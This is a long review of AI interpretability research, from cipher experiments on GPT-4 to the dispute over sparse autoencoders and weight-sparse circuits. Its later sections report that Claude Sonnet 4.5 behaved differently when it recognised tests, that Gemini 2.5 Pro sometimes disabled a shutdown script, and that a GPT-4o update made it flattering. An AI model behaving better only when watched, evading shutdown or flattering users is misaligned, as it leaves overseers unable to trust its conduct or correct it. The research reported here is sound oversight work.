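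The theory also does well on de Regt's test of recognising consequences without exact calculation. Someone who knows that the last steps use tiny patches can expect extra sleeves. They could also guess what happens if the network treats opposite edges of an image as joined, which removes any clue to a patch's position. Kamb and Ganguli trained such a network on handwritten digits, and both it and the formula produced something more like texture than separate digits. The formula matched the network's images less closely than usual, with a median r² of 0.77, but the perfect denoiser scored only 0.15.

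The formula needs every training image, and it is compact only if we don't count them. The theory shows how a small network's images follow from data that people already have. It doesn't compress what the network has learned, which Lillicrap and Kording doubted anyone could do for a trained network. The theory can't derive the images of the networks with attention in the same way. To find out how those networks turn a patchy mosaic into a dog, a researcher would probably have to examine their internal workings.

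## Explaining a language model's errors from the task it was trained on

Kamb and Ganguli worked out what problem a diffusion model solves and derived a formula that predicts its images. Nobody can write such a formula for a language model, but working out what problem it solves can still help predict where it will make mistakes. Cognitive scientists have long explained the behavior of people and animals in this way. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. This bird does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food.

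McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this reasoning to language models. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it, and the "embers" are traces of that training in tasks that seem unrelated to it. The explanation is at the computational level, the top one of Marr's three. McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex. They also expected models to do better when the correct answer is likely text, with a smaller benefit when the input is likely text. Neither how common the task is nor how likely the text is would affect someone who was simply following a rule.

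### Why a likely answer should be easier

The argument uses Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output accounts for the input. The second is the probability of the output text, regardless of the input.

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. "Cat" becomes "dbu" with a shift of 1 and "png" with a shift of 13. For a given shift, only one message fits each coded text, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other message and the second makes no difference. But a trained network usually has some uncertainty about the message, which lets the second factor affect its answer.

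Suppose the coded message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and the model is slightly unsure of the last letter. From the code alone, it might judge "owl" nine times as likely as "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence, "own" is still about 111 times as likely overall. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did answer "own".

McCoy and colleagues claim that because the problem has this form, a model should behave roughly as if it calculated these two factors, but they do not claim that it does.

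### The cipher experiments

The main test used a shift of 13 and three sets of sentences. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of the second set to make a third. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

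They then tried all 25 shifts on the ordinary sentences, each time telling the model the shift and showing it an example. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common in web text. Writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 did worse on it.

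GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from one letter of each word in a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but for numbers, it mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (80% and 82%), which suggests that reversing an order is not hard in itself.

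When the researchers changed one word of a sentence to a similar but unlikely one, GPT-4 decoded it as the likely word more often than the correct one, turning "otters" into "others", for instance. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The argument predicts this for a model that has learned little about how the code relates to the message. But some errors don't fit the argument. GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a less likely word in general, apparently because the instructions were about ciphers.

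The explanation predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. Since they could only compare accuracy with frequencies in existing text, the evidence about common and rare tasks is correlational. A more direct test would train two small models on the same text, adding extra examples of a shift of 2 for one of them.

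Still, the explanation led the researchers to a weakness that an ordinary test would probably have missed. Someone testing whether GPT-4 could decode a cipher would have no obvious reason to try shuffled sentences.

### Models trained to reason

These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 is a 2023 model and the researchers mostly asked it to answer immediately. Asking it to work step by step raised its decoding scores considerably, although likely sentences and common shifts were still easier for it.

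In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well for the most likely sentences, but did better with 13, the common shift, for less likely ones.

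o1-preview scored 100% when it made words from the first letters of the words in a list and 99.9% when it made them from the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Token counts can therefore reveal differences between tasks even when a model makes almost no errors to explain.

More recent results suggest that rare shifts have become much less of an obstacle. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of ways to write instructions for models, included a test on all 25 shifts. With a simple step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 98.4% at its highest effort setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, neither of which was trained as a reasoning model. But every answer was a single seven-letter word chosen from those most likely to occur in text, so the test doesn't show whether o3-mini would have trouble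 with unlikely answers, as o1-preview did. Because o3-mini dates from early 2025, its score is also a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

The 2023 study considered only next-word prediction, on the grounds that it makes up much more of training than the later stage in which models learn to follow instructions. After testing o1-preview, McCoy and colleagues concluded that a complete analysis must include every kind of optimisation used to train a model. That seems right, but it makes the explanation harder to test. They attribute o1-preview's better scores to its training in reasoning and the remaining gaps to next-word prediction, and almost any intermediate result would have fitted that account. Comparing the same model before and after its training in reasoning would be more informative, though outsiders can rarely do this with a company's best models.

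Training the small adding network with a simple objective produced an exact procedure that worked on new sums. It is a counterexample to the view that a system trained only to predict text must be repeating memorised patterns. People sometimes infer this from the training objective, but Keller and Eisenmann argue that the inference rests on a misunderstanding of optimisation. McCoy and colleagues make the weaker claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them.

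### Methods for each of Marr's levels

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) includes the cipher experiments in a broader programme that matches methods for studying minds and brains to Marr's levels.

At the computational level, researchers can compare a model's answers with an ideal solution. Probability theory requires the chances of rain and of no rain to add up to 100%, so estimates of 60% and 50% are inconsistent. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules like this one, in ways that resembled people's errors. When researchers asked about the same event repeatedly, both GPT-4's and people's answers varied most for events of intermediate probability. This similarity in variation is weaker evidence of a shared process, because answers that average close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary.

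At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues suggest asking a model to rate how similar two things are, as psychologists ask people. A statistical method then arranges the items so that similar ones are close together. People judge musical notes as less similar the further apart they are in pitch, except that notes an octave apart seem alike. Their judgments so arranged form a helix, with each note directly above the same note in the octave below. GPT-3's ratings also formed a helix, and GPT-4's ratings of colours formed something like a colour wheel, even though the models had learned about sound and colour from text.

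These results show that written language contains a surprising amount of information about the senses. They are weaker evidence about a model's internal representations. Many texts explain octaves and colour wheels, and a model could use those descriptions to rate each pair without a helix in its activations.

A related method looks for associations that a model's direct answers may not show. When researchers asked GPT-4 whether women are bad at management, it responded with a caution against stereotyping. But when they asked it to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "management" with Ben. The training that changed its direct answers had apparently not removed the association.

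Ku and colleagues recommend methods borrowed from neuroscience, including activation patching, for studying the implementation level. Researchers have used activation patching to identify induction heads, such as those in the GPT-2 circuit, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. Ku and colleagues accept that the implementation and algorithmic levels are not clearly separate in neural networks, since the same weights store what a model has learned and carry out the computation.

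The programme can also predict failures unrelated to unlikely text. People become worse at recognising a face after describing it in words, and worse at some kinds of pattern learning when they think aloud. Ryan Liu and colleagues used findings like these to choose tasks for language models and models that also accept images. The models did worse at recognising faces, classifying strings from an artificial grammar and learning categories with exceptions when they reasoned step by step. These failures seem hard to predict from the next-word training task alone.

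### One pattern of errors, several possible algorithms

An explanation from the training task can correctly account for a model's errors without showing how the model produces its answers. GPT-4 might have had a general but unreliable procedure for shifting letters, and filled the gaps with likely words. Or it might have memorised the coded forms of many common words. Either would make common shifts and likely sentences easier. The owl example also fits both. With a shift of 13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", and a model could confuse the two whether it was working out letters or recalling words.

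McCoy and colleagues looked for behaviour that would distinguish between such accounts. When GPT-4 encoded sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the unlikely ones. They take this as a sign that it may have memorised particular words. In another experiment, GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. The mention may have helped it use a rule it had learned, or it may have recalled pairs of temperatures. The researchers used numbers above 500 to make recall less likely, but could not rule it out.

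Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to recover a model's preferences more directly. They gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, but each model still favoured some. One Gemma model strongly preferred a single shift, and the researchers think this preference may reflect Caesar's use of a shift of 3.

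They call the recovered preferences a prior, and make clear that it summarises the model's behaviour and is not an object stored in the model. In this experiment, it summarises very little beyond the answers themselves. Let yᵢ be the model's log-probabilities for the possible shifts on string i, measured relative to one of them. With no evidence in the strings, the formula for the best estimate u reduces to

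u = (y₁ + … + y_m) / (m + c)

where m is the number of strings and c is a constant that pulls the estimate slightly towards equal preferences. The prior is therefore almost exactly the model's average answer, and can't explain why the model gives that answer. McCoy and colleagues' explanation does more, because they measured how common each shift is in web text, independently of the model.

The method is more useful for describing social bias. Cheng and colleagues used questions with too little information to answer, where a model can choose a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown". One Gemma model had similar bias scores for disability and religion, even though it gave "unknown" a low probability in the disability questions and a high one in the religion questions.

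The best reply to the objection about algorithms is that behaviour is only part of the evidence. McCoy and colleagues point out that we know the task a language model was trained on and the calculations it performs, and that the unknown algorithm in between has to fit both. Ku and colleagues add that a model's departures from the ideal solution show researchers what they need to explain at the lower levels.

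For the cipher, a researcher could look for activations that represent the size of the shift and copy them from a run with a shift of 3 into a run with a shift of 1. If the model then moved every letter by 3, even in rare words and nonsense, that would be good evidence that it uses a general procedure. If the change worked only for common words, it would be more likely that the model relies on memorised words. Several explanations might still fit the results, as happened with the tiny XOR networks. Any such explanation would also have to account for why unlikely sentences are harder for the model, and a circuit found using only ordinary sentences might not do so.

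### Prompts as experiments

Researchers have to collect behaviour carefully if it is to count as evidence about an algorithm. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting a model can be a form of behavioural science. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, in which people search for wording that works on a particular task without trying to learn why. Researchers who use prompts scientifically test a claim that could be false, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves scores on mathematics tests. Holtzman and Tan suggest that if we met intelligent aliens, we could learn things by playing card games with them that would be hard to learn by dissecting them.

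Language models are in some ways easier to study than people. Holtzman and Tan note that a researcher can run many experiments on the same model in parallel, and rerun a test with one detail changed. But changing one detail of a prompt may have effects the researcher did not intend. For example, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17% of the time in words with alternating capitals.

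For this reason, McCoy and colleagues included a control in the temperature experiment. One prompt began with a sentence about Celsius and Fahrenheit, and another with an equally long-winded sentence that added no information. The uninformative sentence also improved GPT-4's accuracy. Without it, the researchers would have credited the whole improvement to the mention of temperature. How experimenters mark answers can matter just as much. When Chen and colleagues asked o3-mini to choose a strategy before decoding, its score at the highest effort setting fell from 98.4% to 24.6%. They attributed the drop largely to answers in the wrong format.

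Careful prompts can also distinguish between causes of an error. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories such as one about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands will say that the person expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person had been fooled. Keller and Eisenmann report that other researchers found many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. In those cases, the model had apparently failed to work out what the person could see, rather than what the person would believe.

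Holtzman and Tan see prompting and mechanistic interpretability as complementary, but say interpretability has so far largely confirmed what researchers already suspected. That criticism seems unfair to some of the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the way the model plans rhymes surprised the researchers who traced it.

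## Full understanding or practical use: the dispute over sparse autoencoders

Some of the harshest critics of interpretability research work in the field themselves, and much of their criticism concerns sparse autoencoders. From late 2023, the field put a great deal of work into them. Researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder would break any activation into recognisable concepts, including ones nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only what a researcher trains it to detect.

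Researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. These scores improved, but nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the features against, so it was hard to know what the improvement meant. Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well and still miss most of the features in the data.

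A team at Google DeepMind that had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders decided to test them on an ordinary task. The researchers reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, people should be able to use them to do something they couldn't easily do otherwise.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on trying to tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. They used a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some test prompts contained new jailbreaks, wording that tricks a model into complying with a harmful request. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

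The researchers compared ordinary linear probes, which can use every number in an activation, with probes limited to one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the autoencoder probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring about 0.999. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No single autoencoder feature could even fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

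The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. Doing so presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders.

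Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoder performed worse than the linear probe. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many concepts and the autoencoder was working properly. Or the concept may exist and the autoencoder missed it. The researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, and gave basic research on them a lower priority.

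In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They concentrated on conditions where good features ought to help most: few training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones. Autoencoder probes had no overall advantage over standard methods such as logistic regression in any of these conditions.

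When both kinds of probe read only the last token of each text, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders, using a method that combined features from every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 datasets, the autoencoders' win rate rose to 19.6%, but the other probes were still reading only the last token. Once those probes could also combine tokens effectively, the rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they had wanted autoencoders to win.

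Their most instructive failure involved a feature that an automatic method had labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English sentences, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The label was wrong, or at least too broad. This is a good reason to judge explanations partly by use, because someone who read only English examples would have had no reason to doubt the label.

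The autoencoders had one modest success. In a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, classifications based on a single feature often differed from the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression could find such mistakes too, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

These comparisons are strong evidence against using autoencoders as classifiers, but weaker evidence that their features are unreal. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of harmful requests, while an autoencoder learns its features without any information about how they will be used. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of a model's own features might help a probe only slightly. Although the linear probe performed better, it did not show how Gemma recognises a harmful request.

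*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits built from a model's own neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, so researchers may not always need to train an autoencoder to study them.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had also dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had helped to explain the small adding network. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Progress had disappointed the team. Autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair made the results of ablations hard to interpret. Newer models also work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, so explaining a single pass through the network covers less of what they do. Models had also begun to behave in ways that seemed worth investigating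 immediately.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic researchers. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, mainly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. They understood little of what was happening inside the model, and autoencoder features worked no better than the simple direction.

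Google DeepMind recommends that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. In the Sonnet case, the goal is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score well on a poor proxy task and still miss any careful deception.

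The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only if those fail. Its members admit that they and others tend to prefer clever techniques. In one of their investigations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished some mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behavior looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they saw no need to look inside it.

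Written reasoning can be misleading, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was. But here the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by changing the prompt. The result seems a reasonable explanation of the behaviour, though it doesn't explain how the network weighs two instructions.

### The case for finding the mechanism

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares experiments on behaviour to looking for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and together they can give a false picture. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program directly, and often exposes mistaken assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. Gao thinks direct inspection matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour,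 for example when a model might be secretly working against its developers.

The Sonnet audit partly supports him. Google DeepMind warns that in such experiments it is hard to tell whether an intervention has removed the model's awareness of the test or changed its behaviour in some other way. If subtracting the direction caused the bad behaviour in some other way, the 8% rate would not show how Sonnet behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Researchers could settle this with an account of the mechanism, but not by measuring the same rate again.

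Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. Someone who gets software to run by changing settings at random doesn't know what will break it again.

Gao also argues that ambitious research has ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can write a description of when a feature activates, replace its real activations with those the description predicts, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve, but it also shows how far researchers are from fully explaining any language model.

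### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao's main evidence comes from networks that are easier to interpret because most of their weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections and the network could less easily spread a concept over many units.

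They tested the networks on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

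The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (units or individual channels that carry information) and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that the token is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

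Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and closes the list with two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list within a list has two open brackets, so after 10 tokens the average is 0.2 and the network correctly closes both. After 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so we would expect the network to close only one.

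Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, and both the complete network and ordinary networks of similar ability made it on long lists. The researchers also fooled the sparse network by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. This is probably the best result for the ambitious side, because the explanation led researchers to a failure they might not otherwise have looked for. It would also count as a success by Google DeepMind's standard, under which inputs designed to test an explanation can serve as a proxy task.

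Gao contrasts these circuits with GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects, which includes 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. For behaviours he considers about as complex, the new circuits need only around half a dozen channels and units. The comparison is not quite fair, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained new networks to be readable, whereas Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing one. Gao's team also chose circuits that looked simple to study closely, and still spent about a day on each.

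Sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They have therefore begun to train sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse network and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect.

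Sparsity may reduce performance less in other parts of a model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters further, until only about 0.4% of the attention connections between tokens remained. The models still predicted text as well as before. But their weights remained dense, so their individual units would not be as easy to interpret as those in Gao and colleagues' networks.

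The small circuits may also not describe what the sparse networks actually do. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, from a research programme run by Anthropic, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the networks' computations. Olah (2025) raises a similar concern about transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Gao and colleagues accept that their test is imperfect. But the bracket errors occurred in the complete network, so the bracket circuit seems to have captured at least part of how the network works.

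### Whether a short explanation exists

Better tools would not help if large models had no explanation short enough for people to use. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, say that years of research have "failed to provide insight into AI behavior" because of a "flawed foundational assumption". They object that a system as complex as a large model may not reduce to mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. They wrote soon after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

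An earlier essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, goes further, arguing that the behaviour of an advanced AI in its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it faster than by running the system. Even if this is true of the whole system, researchers might still explain parts of its behaviour. Nobody can predict next year's weather day by day, but meteorologists can explain why one side of a mountain gets more rain. The essay itself accepts that simplified models could make reliable predictions, but only about a limited range of things.

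The objection is more serious for people who want guarantees. A reader of Gao's post points out that being certain about what a model will do requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would invalidate the answer. Gross and colleagues met this problem on a small scale in their proofs about models that pick the largest of four numbers. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, and he and his colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

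Potts (2025) is more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He replies that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show that a short explanation exists, since a long table of random numbers is also closed and deterministic and can't be summarised.

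Other sceptics told Potts that engineers need results more than theories, or that interpretability had not improved any models. He answers that structural engineers would not want to work without models of wind, and lists cases where analysis led to better designs, such as the discovery of induction heads, which influenced later alternatives to the transformer. Some of his examples count as interpretability only under a broad definition that includes almost any careful study of how models learn and behave, so they are good evidence for the value of studying models, but weaker evidence for the value of reverse-engineering them.

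Potts makes his largest concession on safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on huge amounts of adversarial testing for now. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. The Sonnet audit suggests that they had already begun to fail in 2025.

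### What competition on a metric rewards

Google DeepMind's approach also has critics who want more research on mechanisms. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that people who look inside a model take on extra work and then have to compete with people who don't. If people use a metric to decide which research continues, the surviving methods will be the ones that improve the metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The post gives the example of a system that translates activations into ordinary language. Such a system might help someone monitor a model, but it could also describe thoughts that the activations don't contain.

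The contest over harmful requests fits this criticism fairly well, since it rewarded only detection. But not every task has this problem. Google DeepMind also recommends tasks that test understanding directly, such as one in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Predicting the effect of an intervention also tests understanding. Kantamneni and colleagues could see from average scores that the living-room feature was a poor classifier, but they learned what was wrong with its label by asking why it had failed.

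*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes a middle position, proposing to judge research both by how well it explains a model and by what people can do with the explanation. This seems sensible, as long as nobody treats success on one measure as proof of success on the other.

### What the evidence can settle

The experiments mostly concern what is feasible. They show that current sparse autoencoders are rarely the best way to detect a known concept, and that researchers can trace some simple mechanisms in small networks trained for the purpose. They don't show whether anyone could explain a large model completely. Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out that possibility, and regards reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work.

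The two sides also disagree about how soon research needs to be useful, and these experiments can't settle that. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years, so it especially values research that could help by then. Someone who expected human-level AI to take several decades could accept every result about autoencoders and still prefer Gao's programme. The team argues, however, that frequent tests speed up research on any timescale, and Gao agrees that good feedback is essential.

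Google DeepMind and Gao mean much the same thing by "understanding". Google DeepMind presents the Sonnet audit as proof that researchers can do valuable work without deep understanding. It doesn't claim that the audit produced such understanding, although Sharkey and colleagues' definition, which requires only the ability to use knowledge of a mechanism, might seem to favour the pragmatists. Gao thinks that people will eventually need more understanding.

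### Where the teams stand in late 2026

Google DeepMind's team remains the clearest example of the pragmatic position. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead". The team still uses sparse autoencoders to explore models when it doesn't know what to look for.

OpenAI's researchers have proposed building a series of sparse, readable networks with capabilities up to GPT-3's level, although Gao's post does not commit the company to his views. Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such networks, far more than in ordinary networks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026)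 looks for circuits in existing dense models instead.

Anthropic does both kinds of research. Its staff used a simple direction to audit Sonnet 4.5, and they have also continued to study mechanisms, as in the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A 2026 note on its Transformer Circuits Thread measured how each effective weight between parts of a trained transformer affects the model's errors. Some large weights were harmful by-products of the way the network packs many features into limited space, and helpful weights could be large or small. Researchers who follow only the largest weights may therefore trace connections that do nothing useful and miss some that the model needs.
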